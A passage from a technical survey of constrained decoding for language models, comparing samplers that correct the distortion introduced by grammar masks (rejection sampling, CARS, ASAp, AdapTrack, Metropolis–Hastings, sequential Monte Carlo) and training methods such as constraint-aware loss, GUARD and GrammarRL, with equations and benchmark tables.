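The estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the outputs cover more of the grammar. Sometimes one output is enough, as in Park and colleagues' binary-string example, where drawing 00000 once shows that hardly any of the model's strings that start with 0 are permitted.

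However, exploring only one branch can make the distortion worse. Suppose the first output in the three-bit example is 001. ASAp records that half of the strings starting with 00 are forbidden and lowers its estimate for a first 0 from 1 to 3/4. Its estimate for a first 1 stays at 1 because it has not explored any strings starting with 1. The next output is 100 with probability 4/7, further from the correct 1/3 than the mask's 1/2. The error disappears only when ASAp has explored the other branches too.

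A realistic grammar has far more branches, so ASAp can need thousands of outputs before it starts to converge. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 ASAp outputs for the SQLite grammar were further from the conditional distribution than outputs from ordinary masking. ASAp's first output always comes from ordinary masking, so if the file agent acts on the first answer, it still deletes the file 90% of the time.

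Parys and colleagues avoid this problem with CARS, a method that combines ASAp's memory with rejection sampling. The model writes without a mask, but it cannot repeat any prefix that CARS has recorded as invalid. After each attempt, CARS checks every prefix of the output and records every next token that would have broken the rule. It never removes a permitted output, and the remaining outputs keep their relative probabilities. Every accepted output, including the first, therefore follows the conditional distribution exactly.

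Checking the neighbouring tokens speeds up learning considerably. Suppose a grammar permits sums of zeros and ones, such as 1+0+1, and the model writes "0++". An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, rules out only outputs that begin with "0++", which have 9% of the probability in Parys and colleagues' example. CARS also rules out outputs that begin with "+", "2" or "01", so it removes more than 60% of the probability.

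For one XML grammar, CARS produced 100 valid outputs in 440 attempts, whereas neither rejection sampling nor the older adaptive method managed it in 2,000. On the database questions, the results with Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Method | Correct queries | Complete outputs generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |

The gain in accuracy comes from conditioning, since rejection sampling and CARS follow the same distribution. CARS samples from it with little more computation than masking.

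CARS works less well when the rule forbids many unlikely outputs that have no common beginning. If a rule requires a particular token in position 20, each failed attempt eliminates only one of a huge number of 19-token beginnings. On one SQLite task, no exact method produced 100 valid outputs within 2,000 attempts with either Qwen model tested. The stored probabilities also depend on the prompt, so an agent that receives a new prompt for every decision cannot reuse them.

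*AdapTrack* applies a similar correction while the model is writing. In the earlier matrix-rank example, the model chooses `matrix` with probability 60.46%. When the engine blocks `rank`, the decoder revises that probability to 0.55%. It therefore keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%. Otherwise it deletes the text from `matrix` onward and chooses another beginning, such as one that leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`.

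The same procedure would reduce deletions in the file example from 90% to about 8%. The proof in *AdapTrack* covers only outputs that the search has explored. Unexplored branches still have an estimated future validity of 1, so the first finished output may not follow the conditional distribution exactly.

*AdapTrack* also ran a test on 1,000 code files from GitHub in which the next step was to call a renamed TensorFlow function. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B chose the right function in 21.7% of the files without a mask, 35.6% with a mask and 49.3% with backtracking. On two sets of general programming problems, backtracking improved on masking by 0.6 to 5 percentage points across four models. The larger gains came from tasks designed around the problem that backtracking solves.

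### Weighting masked outputs

Masking divides each output's probability by $W$, the product of the valid masses along the output's path. Importance weighting keeps the mask but reverses this division by drawing several masked outputs and choosing one with probability proportional to $W$. In the three-bit example, $W$ is 1/2 for 001 and 010 and 1/4 for 100. Since masking produces 100 twice as often as each of the others, the weights make all three equally likely when the sample is large.

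A small sample may not contain the outputs that should have been common. In the file example, "delete" has a weight of 0.01 and "hold" a weight of 0.99. But if the decoder draws four outputs, there is a 66% chance that all four are "delete", in which case the weights make no difference. The agent deletes the file 67% of the time with four candidates and 25% of the time with sixteen. Rejection sampling is exact and takes about nine attempts on average in this example.

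Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which makes a sequence of random changes to one output. It starts with a masked output $y$ and proposes a replacement $y'$, also drawn under the mask. If $r(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current output is $y$, the algorithm accepts the replacement with probability

$$\alpha(y, y') = \min\left\{1, \frac{p(y')\, r(y \mid y')}{p(y)\, r(y' \mid y)}\right\}.$$

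The rule uses the model's original probabilities $p$ instead of the conditional ones, because dividing both probabilities by $G$ would not change their ratio. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues test three kinds of proposal. The first cuts the current output at a random position and generates a new ending. The second does the same but is more likely to cut where the model was uncertain. The third generates a whole new output from scratch, which simplifies the acceptance probability to $\min\{1, W(y')/W(y)\}$.

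In the three-bit example, when each proposal is generated from scratch, the sampler always accepts a change from 100 to 001 or 010 but accepts the reverse only half the time. The probability of 100 falls from 1/2 to 3/8 after one step and 11/32 after two, and approaches 1/3. The file example takes longer: the probability of deletion is still 34% after ten steps.

More steps never increase the distance from the conditional distribution, unlike with ASAp. But the output doesn't show how many steps are enough. In the bracket example with Qwen3-8B, a sampler that restarts each time would need about 19,000 proposals on average to find the empty string, which has almost all the conditional probability.

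On program-synthesis puzzles, ten steps with restarts reduced the measured KL divergence about fivefold relative to masking. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues measured this divergence from the unconstrained model, so the remaining distortion is unknown. They also used the outputs as starting inputs for a fuzzer, which looks for bugs by running software on many random variations of its inputs. In an hour, the fuzzer reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code with inputs generated by masking and 33.7% with those from the best Metropolis–Hastings variant. Another variant was closer to the conditional distribution, so greater fidelity did not always produce more useful tests.

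Sequential Monte Carlo, which Loula and colleagues (2025) applied to constrained generation, corrects outputs before they are complete. Dang and colleagues describe three operations that the method repeats at each token:

1. It extends each of several partial outputs, called particles, by one masked token.
2. It multiplies the weight of each particle by the valid mass at that step.
3. It draws a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones multiply and others disappear.

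The correction can start as soon as a particle loses valid mass. In the three-bit example, particles that start with 1 lose half their weight at the second bit, which restores the correct proportions if there are many particles. In the file example, the weights change only at the last token, so the method does no better than importance weighting.

The results converge to the conditional distribution as the number of particles grows. Using a single particle is the same as ordinary masking. In Dang and colleagues' tests on database questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 59.8% correctly with one particle, 65.4% with four and 67.2% with eight. Eight particles require about eight times as much generation as one, although a server can process them in parallel.

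Parys and colleagues tested Metropolis–Hastings with ten steps and Lipkin and colleagues' version of sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles on the same kind of questions. The two methods scored 56.9% and 56.7%, about as well as CARS, but used ten outputs per question, while CARS used 1.11. If the model often obeys the rule, discarding its failures takes fewer outputs than correcting a distorted sample. Weighting has an advantage if valid outputs are too rare for rejection sampling, because every masked output that finishes is usable.

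### Why exact future validity is hard to compute

A decoder could sample exactly in one attempt if it had the future validity of every prefix, but Nie and colleagues prove that computing future validity is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting a puzzle's solutions, and computer scientists do not expect the hardest of them to have efficient algorithms.

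The proof needs only a very simple language model, one that chooses each of $n$ characters uniformly from an alphabet of $m$ characters. After a first character $v$, the model is equally likely to write any of $m^{n-1}$ endings, so

$$\Phi(v) = \frac{\text{number of permitted strings of length } n \text{ that start with } v}{m^{n-1}}.$$

Multiplying each first character's future validity by $m^{n-1}$ and adding the results gives the number of permitted strings of length $n$. A fast way to compute future validity would therefore also be a fast way to count a grammar's strings, which is a #P-complete problem. The difficulty comes from ambiguous grammars, which can derive the same string in several ways. For unambiguous grammars, a program can count the strings efficiently.

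Real language models add a second difficulty, even if the rule is trivial. Suppose a model writes 40 random digits, checks them against an encrypted password, and then writes "open" if they match and "closed" otherwise. The rule permits only outputs that end in "open". Every output from the conditional distribution would contain the password, so a method that sampled quickly from every such distribution could crack passwords.

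This rules out a sampler that is exact and fast for every model and rule. Rejection sampling is still exact without computing future validity, but it takes more attempts. Approximate values of future validity may also be good enough, and computing them exactly is practical if the permitted set is small.

When only a few answers are permitted, such as approving or denying a refund, the developer can remove the distortion completely. The developer runs the model on every permitted answer, which can be done in one batch, multiplies the token probabilities within each answer, and rescales the results once so that they sum to 1. If the tokenizer can split an answer in several ways, the developer also has to choose one tokenization or add up the probabilities of all of them.

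Nie and colleagues applied exact values to their sets of JSON records with Qwen3-8B. This reduced the distances, which had ranged from 0.174 to 0.681, to zero apart from rounding error. The model's probabilities at each prefix depend on the prompt, so a new prompt would require a new calculation. That is reasonable for four options but takes a lot of computation for the largest set, which had 2,000 records and 4,232 distinct prefixes.

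Nie and colleagues also say exact computation is tractable for regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata recognize. Their largest test handled 614 million permitted bit strings with 496 automaton states, but the model in that test chose each bit independently. Parys and colleagues point out that such shortcuts are not available for real language models. A real model can continue two prefixes differently even when both reach the same automaton state.

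### Cheap estimates of future validity

The simplest approximation looks one token ahead. For each allowed token, it adds up the probabilities of the tokens that the rule would allow next. A token that leaves few likely continuations gets a low score. To avoid running the model again, the cheap version reuses the current step's probabilities as a guess at the next step's. Nie and colleagues compared this with more expensive estimates, using a toy language model and the grammar of balanced brackets:

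| Estimate of future validity | Total variation distance | Extra model runs per token |
|---|---|---|
| None (masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One token ahead, reused probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One token ahead, new probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| Eight trial continuations per token | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| Exact | 0.014 | 0, after advance calculation |

The low-compute version reduced the distance by 14%, and exact computation reduced it by 97%. The remaining distance of 0.014 reflects random error in a test with 10,000 samples. Trial continuations do nearly as well, but they require 86 extra model runs per token, which is too slow for ordinary use.

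Looking one token ahead can also make the distortion worse. On four sets of JSON records with another toy model, it reduced the distance from 0.247 to 0.008 on one set but increased it on the other three, for example from 0.577 to 0.604. It fails when a token completely changes what may follow, because the reused probabilities are then poor estimates.

Nie and colleagues also give a guarantee for approximate values. If every estimate at a step is within $\delta$ of the truth, and $\bar\Phi$ is the average future validity under the mask, the total variation distance at that step is at most

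$$\frac{\delta}{\bar\Phi - \delta}, \qquad \text{provided } \delta < \bar\Phi.$$

The smaller the chance of a valid ending, the more accurate the estimates must be. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 requires errors below 0.005 when $\bar\Phi = 0.467$, and below 0.00001 when $\bar\Phi = 0.001$. The guarantee is also pessimistic. With 64 trial continuations per token on the brackets, it allowed a distance of up to 1.06, above the maximum possible distance of 1, but the measured distance was 0.036.

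### Estimates from a second model or the parser

To estimate future validity, Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model as a simpler imitation of the language model. A hidden Markov model generates text by moving randomly between a fixed number of hidden states. Its next step depends only on the current state, so a program can calculate exactly how likely its text is to satisfy a finite automaton within the length limit. The decoder uses that probability to steer the particles in sequential Monte Carlo. The weights correct for a poor imitation, so the method still converges as the number of particles grows.

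Dang and colleagues trained the imitation on two million outputs from Llama-3.1-8B. Generating those outputs took about two hours on one processor, and fitting the imitation took up to three more. Generation then took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long as unconstrained generation, depending on the number of hidden states. With 16 particles, accuracy on function calls rose from 69.7% to about 71.5%.

On database questions with eight particles, accuracy was 69.1% with the imitation and 67.2% with ordinary masking in the same sampler. A mask that also accounted for the length limit reached 69.0% without any imitation, and its generation took only 1.1 times as long as unconstrained generation. With one particle, the imitation lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2%. Most of the improvement on this task therefore seems to come from the better mask.

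SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, collects 1,000 unconstrained outputs for a grammar and labels each one as valid or invalid. A small statistical model then learns to predict validity from three features that the engine already has: the parser's position in the grammar, the symbol it is partway through reading, and the next token. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by the predicted chance of a valid ending. The mask still applies, so a bad prediction can distort the output but cannot permit a forbidden one.

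Training takes at most five minutes per grammar. With Mistral-7B, the version based on logistic regression was closer than masking to the conditional distribution on 12 of 14 grammars for expressions about bits. It took 2.5 seconds per output, versus 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Özgü and colleagues suggest that it was faster than masking because it avoided beginnings that forced long endings. They measured the distance only over valid outputs that the unconstrained model had produced in 1,000 attempts, so the results provide little evidence about rarer outputs.

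There is little evidence beyond those grammars. The same version came closer than masking on three of four database queries and did worse on the fourth, the only one that combined several tables. The method also needs valid examples to learn from, and if these are as rare as in the SQLite test, 1,000 outputs would contain about four.

SHIM reduces the model's text so far to a few facts about grammar. The partial outputs for two refund requests can leave the parser in exactly the same state, even though the model would approve one request and deny the other. If the two outputs have different chances of ending validly, the correction can only learn an average of those chances.

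### Drafting freely and constraining afterwards

Reddy and colleagues address the distortion by changing the context instead of the sampler. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then produces the final record under an ordinary mask with the draft in its context. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 15.2% with masking alone to 39.0%.

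The improvement does not come from sampling the original conditional distribution more faithfully. With draft $d$ and prompt $x$, the probability of a final output $y$ is

$$\sum_d p(d \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, d),$$

where $q$ is the masked distribution given both the prompt and the draft. The gain comes from the room to reason that the draft provides. The second step then mostly involves copying an answer into the required fields, so the mask usually removes less probability.

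Drafting can also prevent distortion in the file example. If the draft concludes that the agent should hold the file, the model will probably start its answer with `ho`, and the mask has little to correct. But if the draft recommends "delay", the original problem remains, because "delay" is still not a permitted answer. If the draft refuses the request, the second step must turn the refusal into a permitted answer, unless the software checks for refusals or the schema includes a refusal option.

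The guarantee does not cover the draft, because the draft is unconstrained. Drafting requires an extra generation, but developers can combine it with any of the samplers, since it improves the context the samplers condition on.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares each method's guarantee about the distribution. All the methods keep finished outputs within the rule if the engine is correct.

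| Method | Guarantee about the distribution | Extra computation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Exact | $1/G$ attempts on average | About 2 attempts per database query, about 250 per SQLite script |
| CARS | Exact | Fewer attempts as it learns | Queries correct: 57.8%, masking 52.5% |
| ASAp | Exact only in the limit | Up to thousands of outputs | Worse than masking after 100 SQLite scripts |
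| AdapTrack | Correct ratios among explored outputs | Rewriting after each backtrack | Renamed functions correct: 49.3%, masking 35.6% |
| Importance weighting | Exact only in the limit | One output per candidate | File example: 67% deletions with 4 candidates, 25% with 16 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | Exact only in the limit | Up to one output per step | Measured divergence about 5 times lower after 10 steps |
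| Sequential Monte Carlo | Exact only in the limit | One output per particle | Queries correct: 67.2% with 8 particles, 59.8% with 1 |
| The same with a hidden Markov model | Exact only in the limit | Training, then 3.1 to 10.2 times the time per token | Queries correct: 69.1% with 8 particles |
| One-step lookahead | None useful in practice | Almost none | 14% closer on brackets, worse on 3 of 4 JSON sets |
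| Trial continuations | Exact only in the limit | 86 model runs per token with 8 trials | Distance cut from 0.418 to 0.018 |
| Exact future validity | Exact | Scoring every permitted prefix | JSON distances cut to zero |
| SHIM | None | 1,000 training outputs per grammar | Closer than masking on 12 of 14 grammars |
| Free draft, then mask | None; the context changes | One extra generation | Mathematics problems correct: 39.0%, masking alone 15.2% |

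The percentages come from different experiments, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. For example, the two sequential Monte Carlo rows are based on a different sample of database questions than the CARS row.

For short menus, scoring every option removes the distortion with little computation. For longer outputs that often satisfy the rule without constraints, rejection sampling or CARS removes it in a few attempts. The problem is harder for long outputs that rarely satisfy the rule without constraints, such as the SQLite scripts. The available methods reduce the distortion in these cases, but developers cannot easily measure by how much, because that requires samples from the conditional distribution.

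### A test for deployed systems

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although Parys and colleagues also tested one with 70 billion. Several also drew many outputs from the same prompt, which gives adaptive methods time to learn, but a deployed agent often draws one output and acts on it. A convincing test would therefore restart the sampler for every request and record only the output the agent would use.

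Researchers should test the sampling method as they would test masking itself, using short menus of actions for which they can calculate the conditional distribution exactly. They should then compare how often the method selects the most harmful action with the probability of that action under the conditional distribution.

Estimating a probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes up to about 9,600 outputs per prompt. That margin is too wide for rare actions. If an agent should delete a file once in 10,000 requests, the estimate would miss a hundredfold increase. Showing that the rate is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 outputs without a deletion.

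Some test prompts should make valid outputs rare. An attacker could do this by persuading the model to answer in prose. Rejection sampling might then run out of attempts, while a sampler with few particles might return something close to the masked distribution without warning. The researchers should count unanswered requests and long delays as well as distorted choices.

The method should also beat simple alternatives that use the same amount of computation, in particular a few unconstrained attempts followed by a masked one. For long outputs, where exact calculation is impossible, researchers could run rejection sampling offline for as long as necessary and compare the method's outputs with the resulting reference set. At 250 attempts per valid output, a set of 10,000 outputs would take 2.5 million attempts, which would be practical for a few important schemas but not for every schema a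 provider's customers write.

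## Whether constraint-aware training removes the distortion

Better samplers leave the model unchanged and do extra work for each output. Developers can also train a model for the mask it will run under, in the hope that ordinary masking then gives good outputs in a single attempt. Such training could improve three different things:

- valid mass, so that the mask has less to remove
- closeness to the original model's conditional distribution
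- closeness to the data or the task, meaning how well the deployed outputs match a set of examples or how often they are correct

Each can improve without the others. In the file example, the original model's conditional distribution deletes the file 8.3% of the time. If a developer fine-tunes the model until it always answers "delete", its valid mass is 1 at every step and its masked distribution equals its own conditional distribution. But its total variation distance from the original model's conditional distribution is 0.917. Distortion after training therefore has to be measured as distance from the original model. Whether deleting the file was correct is a separate question that depends on the task.

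### Training only the choice among allowed tokens

In ordinary training, the model reads a text and assigns a probability to each next token. The loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, splits this loss into two parts. If $y$ is the correct token and $Z$ is the valid mass,

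$$-\ln p(y) = \underbrace{-\ln Z}_{\text{leaving the allowed set}} \; + \; \underbrace{\left(-\ln \frac{p(y)}{Z}\right)}_{\text{choosing within it}}.$$

Constraint-aware training uses only the loss after masking and renormalization, dropping the part that penalizes probability on forbidden tokens. The mask will remove those tokens anyway, so the model does not have to learn to avoid them.

Suppose a program may use the variables x and y but not z, and the correct next token is x. The model gives x, y and z probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.204. The allowed tokens x and y have a total probability of 0.6, so the probability placed on z accounts for −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.511 of the loss. Masking z raises the probability of x to 0.5, so the choice between x and y accounts for the remaining −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693.

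The split also applies to the gradient, which tells the training program how to change each token's score. A negative number means that training raises the score:

| Part of the loss | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the allowed set | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Choosing within it | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary loss | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training lowers the score of z. Constraint-aware training has no direct effect on it.

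Kim proves that minimizing the constraint-aware loss brings the masked probabilities as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the frequencies in the training data. For example, if x follows a certain prefix four times and y follows it once, the model could give x, y and a forbidden token probabilities of (0.8, 0.2, 0) or (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). Both minimize the constraint-aware loss, because both become 0.8 and 0.2 after masking, but only the first minimizes the ordinary loss.

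The constraint-aware loss, summed over all the tokens of an output including the stop token, is minus the logarithm of the output's masked probability, so training fits the masked distribution over whole outputs directly to the data. This does not bring the masked distribution closer to the model's conditional distribution, and can move the two further apart. In the three-bit example, suppose the training data contain 001, 010 and 100 equally often. A model that fits them perfectly produces each with probability 1/3 under the mask. After a first 1, the mask allows only 0, so the loss at that step is zero whatever the model predicts. If the unmasked model gives that 0 a probability of only 0.1 and makes no other errors, its conditional distribution produces 100 less than 5% of the time. Rejection sampling and CARS would reproduce this error, so those samplers are unsuitable for a model trained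 this way.

Errors in the engine also affect training. The method assumes that the mask allows every token in the training data. If a faulty engine masks a valid token, that token's probability after masking is zero and its loss is infinite. Deleting the example avoids the infinite loss but removes a correct output from the training data.

### What the model no longer has to learn

Kim gives three theorems on why a model might benefit from relying on the mask to enforce the rule. The first concerns the model's width, the number of values in the hidden state from which its last layer calculates the token scores. Suppose there are five variable names, any two of which may be in scope, and the hidden state is a single number $h$. The last layer can give the names the scores 0, $h$, 2$h$, 3$h$ and 4$h$. If the mask allows only two names, adjusting $h$ can produce any ratio between their probabilities.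 Without a mask, the scores can only rise, fall or stay level along the list, so the second and fourth names can never both score higher than the third. To exclude the other three names for every possible pair, a model without a mask needs a hidden state of at least four numbers.

In general, suppose a rule allows at most $m$ tokens per step, with $m \ge 2$, and that these can be any $m$ tokens from a pool of at least $2m+1$. The smallest sufficient widths are

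$$w_{\text{constraint-aware}} = m - 1, \qquad w_{\text{ordinary}} = 2m.$$

The theorem assumes that the rest of the model can produce any hidden state the last layer needs. It concerns what a model of a given width can represent, so training may still fail to find the solution.

The second theorem covers rules that take several layers of computation to evaluate. It assumes that the rule selects one of several non-overlapping groups of tokens, and that a visible tag determines the groups and the correct probabilities within each. A model that favors the wrong group gives the right one at most half of its probability, which adds at least ln 2 to the loss. To keep the average excess loss at or below $\varepsilon$, an ordinary model can therefore favor the wrong group in at most $\varepsilon/\ln 2$ of cases (about 1.4% for an excess loss of 0.01), and it needs enough layers to be that accurate.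 A constraint-aware model does not need to evaluate the rule, because the mask supplies the group. The proof does not extend directly to overlapping groups, such as the variables in scope at different points in a program.

According to the third theorem, constraint-aware training gives an expected loss after masking no higher than that of ordinary training on the same number of examples. The assumptions are strong. The model's scores must change linearly with its parameters, and training must fit every example with the smallest possible change to those parameters. Ordinary training requires an additional change to suppress forbidden tokens, and the theorem assumes that the effect of this change on unseen prefixes averages to zero. Kim notes that real training may not satisfy these conditions.

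### Experiments on artificial languages

Kim tested the predictions on small models trained from scratch with a vocabulary of 134 tokens. In the width experiment, each statement lists 12 of 61 variable names as usable, gives one of 12 functions, and ends with a variable. The function determines how likely each variable is. The theorem predicts that a constraint-aware model needs a width of 11 and an ordinary model needs 24. Kim reports excess loss, which is zero for perfect predictions and 0.28 for a model that guesses evenly among the 12 usable names.

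With constraint-aware training, excess loss fell from 0.01 at width 10 to 0.0004 at width 11. With ordinary training, it stayed above 0.8 at every tested width below 24 and was still 0.054 at width 64, though that last figure includes loss from forbidden names, which a mask would remove. With a mask, the ordinary model's excess loss at width 64 was 0.027, compared with 0.0005 for the constraint-aware model. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance from the correct probabilities is at most the square root of half the excess loss, which is about 0.12 for the ordinary model and 0.016 for the constraint-aware one. Doubling the training reduced the ordinary model's masked excess loss to 0.016, so slow learning explains part of the gap.

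The advantage of constraint-aware training nearly disappeared when Kim kept the same 12 names in scope throughout. At width 12, both methods then reached an excess loss of about 0.0002. Constraint-aware training seems to help mainly when the allowed tokens keep changing and the model would otherwise have to work out which ones they are.

In the depth experiment, an arithmetic formula selects one of five groups of four names. Ordinary models had an excess loss of about 1.1 with two layers and 0.53 with eight, while constraint-aware models stayed near 0.00003 at every depth. But over 99.6% of the ordinary models' loss came from choosing the wrong group, which the mask prevents. With the mask on, their excess loss was only about 0.002. The constraint-aware models' excess loss was still 54 to 91 times lower, but both kinds of model were close to perfect.

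The data experiment used up to 36 million examples, with 16 independently generated training sets of each size. Constraint-aware models trained on 2.4 million examples had an average masked excess loss of 0.0004, while ordinary models had 0.0073 even with 36 million. The gap remained when Kim chose the learning rate separately for each method.

These experiments measure closeness to data unusually precisely because Kim knew the true probabilities. They do not measure distance from an original model's conditional distribution, since there was no original model. Their relevance to large models is also uncertain. Under the width theorem, an ordinary model needs a width of 200 to handle an agent's choice among 100 changing actions, and Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096. Rules that take many steps to evaluate are more likely to be difficult for a model of that size.

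### Masked training on real translations

An earlier system, GraFT, used the same loss to fine-tune an existing language model. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes how GraFT translates instructions for robots into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. One example tells a robot to go to the red room and then push a box into the green room. GraFT first replaces the phrases for places and actions with numbered placeholders, then translates the simplified sentence with T5, an older language model. At each step, the grammar allows between 1 and 20 of the about 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. During training, the engine follows the correct translation instead of the model's own output, so an early mistake does not change the later masks.

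After training on 2,000 examples, GraFT translated 99.1% to 99.9% of the test sentences correctly on three benchmarks. The best results for an earlier system, NL2TL, ranged from 90.0% to 98.2%. Both systems did much worse on new kinds of text. When English and colleagues trained them on two benchmarks and tested them on the third, GraFT scored 21% to 63% and NL2TL scored 15% to 60%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the masked loss, because NL2TL also uses a different model to insert the placeholders and generates translations without a mask. A model trained in the ordinary way and then run under GraFT's mask might have done nearly as well. English and colleagues also prove that the masked loss is never higher than the ordinary one. This holds for every model, trained or not, because masking never lowers the correct token's probability, so a lower loss curve during training is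 not evidence of a better model.

### Depending on the mask

A constraint-aware model may be safe to use only with the mask on. In Kim's depth experiment, the constraint-aware models favored the permitted group about one time in five without the mask, no better than chance. They had learned to choose within a group but not which group the rule permitted.

Ordinary training makes violations rare, and a mask blocks the ones that remain. Suppose a configuration error leaves the mask off for one request in 1,000. If an ordinary model breaks the rule once in 10,000 unmasked outputs, the system breaks it about once in 10 million requests. With a constraint-aware model that gives half of its probability to forbidden tokens, the system breaks it about once in 2,000 requests.

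The mask might be missing because a developer switched it off after a compatibility problem, or because someone ran copied weights on a server that does not support the grammar. A different engine could also apply a looser mask than the one used in training, and the extra tokens it allows would then have arbitrary probabilities. *The Constraint Tax* found that one small model's accuracy under a constraint changed between two popular serving engines, and recommends that benchmark reports name the engine along with the model. Naming the engine matters even more when the model's training relied on a particular mask.

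Changing the rule on purpose creates a similar problem. Suppose a company trains a refund model with only "approve" and "deny" available, and later adds "escalate". The model never learned when to avoid that answer, so it might escalate every request or none. The company would have to retrain the model before relying on the new option.

The mask also doesn't cover everything a model writes, since many agents reason freely before they fill in a constrained record. If a model has not learned which actions the rule forbids, it may plan one of them while reasoning, and the mask then forces it to take a different action. Developers also lose a warning sign, because low valid mass no longer suggests that the model was inclined to refuse or to answer in another way.

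Kim's own equations suggest a compromise. When several rules apply in sequence, each contributes a separate term to the ordinary loss, and developers can give each term its own weight:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss within the final allowed set} + \sum_j \lambda_j \cdot \text{loss from breaking rule } j.$$

Setting every $\lambda_j$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting every one to 0 gives constraint-aware training. A developer could use 0 for a rule about brackets and at least 1 for a rule against issuing dangerous commands. The model would then rely on the mask for syntax but learn to avoid dangerous commands without it. Kim's experiments cover only the case where every $\lambda_j$ is 0.

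### Training towards the conditional distribution

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) presents GUARD, which trains a copy of the model to imitate the original's distribution conditioned on the rule. GUARD then samples from the copy without a mask and guarantees compliance by discarding every output that breaks the rule. The training makes these rejections less frequent.

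They also explain that training alone is not enough, because fine-tuning always leaves some chance of a violation and matching the conditional distribution exactly can be infeasible. The password example showed that no sampler can be both exact and fast for every model and rule. They prove a similar limit for trained models, using logic puzzles instead of passwords and assuming that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check). The theorem still allows a good approximation for an ordinary schema.

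GUARD's central equation separates the remaining distortion from the waste. Let $p^*$ be the original model's conditional distribution, $r$ the trained copy, $r^*$ the copy's distribution after rejection, and $A$ the share of its outputs that pass the check. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, r) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, r^*) + \ln\frac{1}{A}.$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so reducing the left-hand side lowers the upper bound on both. For the untrained model, the distortion is zero, so the sum equals the waste.

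In the first experiment, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens containing the word "amazing". Before training, it succeeded in about one in 435 attempts, which makes the second term about 6.07. After training, 41.6% of outputs passed and the term fell to 0.88, while the outputs stayed close to the conditional distribution. In the second experiment, a GPT-2 model had to write happy endings for stories with sad openings. Training raised the pass rate from 0.5% to 30.6%, so a valid story took about three attempts instead of 200.

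The experiments also show that a model can comply more often and still move away from the conditional distribution. Asking for the word "amazing" in the prompt produced many valid outputs without training, but the word tended to appear near the beginning and the texts resembled one another. In the conditional distribution, the word appears fairly evenly throughout the text. Fine-tuning on valid samples from the original model stayed closer to that distribution but improved slowly because valid samples were rare. The best method started from the prompted model and then learned from its own valid outputs, weighted to match the conditional distribution. It used 800,000 samples for the first task and up to 1.5 million for the second, a lot of computation for a rule that a developer might soon change.

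A developer could also mask the trained copy instead of rejecting its outputs. Masking never lowers the probability of a permitted output, so the KL divergence of $p^*$ from the resulting distribution is at most $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, r)$. But for the "amazing" task this bound is at least 0.88, so it does not rule out considerable distortion.

The constraint-aware loss could correct the masked distribution more directly. The developer would collect samples from the original model's conditional distribution offline, using rejection sampling or CARS, and then train on them with that loss. In the file example, 8.3% of the samples would be "delete". The trained model would learn to begin its masked answer with `del` 8.3% of the time, so a single masked pass would reproduce the conditional distribution. For realistic rules, the result would be approximate and depend on how well the training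 prompts represent those in use. The experiments on GUARD and on constraint-aware training did not include this combination.

Matching the original model is not always the right goal, since rules often require behavior that the model rarely shows. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) describes a planning system that uses a small auxiliary model to steer a language model towards plans that satisfy a set of rules. Some plans require the actions SLEEP and PLUGIN, which never occurred in about 100 million tokens of the language model's free output. An auxiliary model trained to imitate the language model therefore gave those actions almost no probability and steered away from steps the rules required. An untrained version that treated all tokens alike did not have this problem. The two versions' overall scores differed by a few points, and each did better on some groups of tasks.

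### Rewards for outputs written under a mask

GrammarRL uses reinforcement learning, which lets a model try out answers and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, designed it for cases where developers have many inputs but no correct answers to train on. Training repeats three steps:

1. For each input, the current model writes four outputs under the mask. Three are random samples, and the fourth comes from beam search, which extends several promising partial outputs in parallel.
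2. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output without the mask. The direct reward is higher if the output is likely given the input. The reverse reward is higher if the input is likely given the output, because such an output has kept more of the input's information.
3. The training program compares each output's combined reward with the average of the other three. It makes better outputs more likely and worse ones less likely, with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

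After training, the model uses ordinary greedy decoding under the mask. Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks. The models had to translate English into glosses (written labels for signs in a sign language), sort scientific abstracts into categories, and extract names from sentences. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Task | Model size | Before training | Direct reward only | Reverse reward only | Both rewards |
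|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 1B | 0.342 | 0.456 | 0.554 | 0.570 |
| Glosses | 8B | 0.611 | 0.681 | 0.744 | 0.754 |
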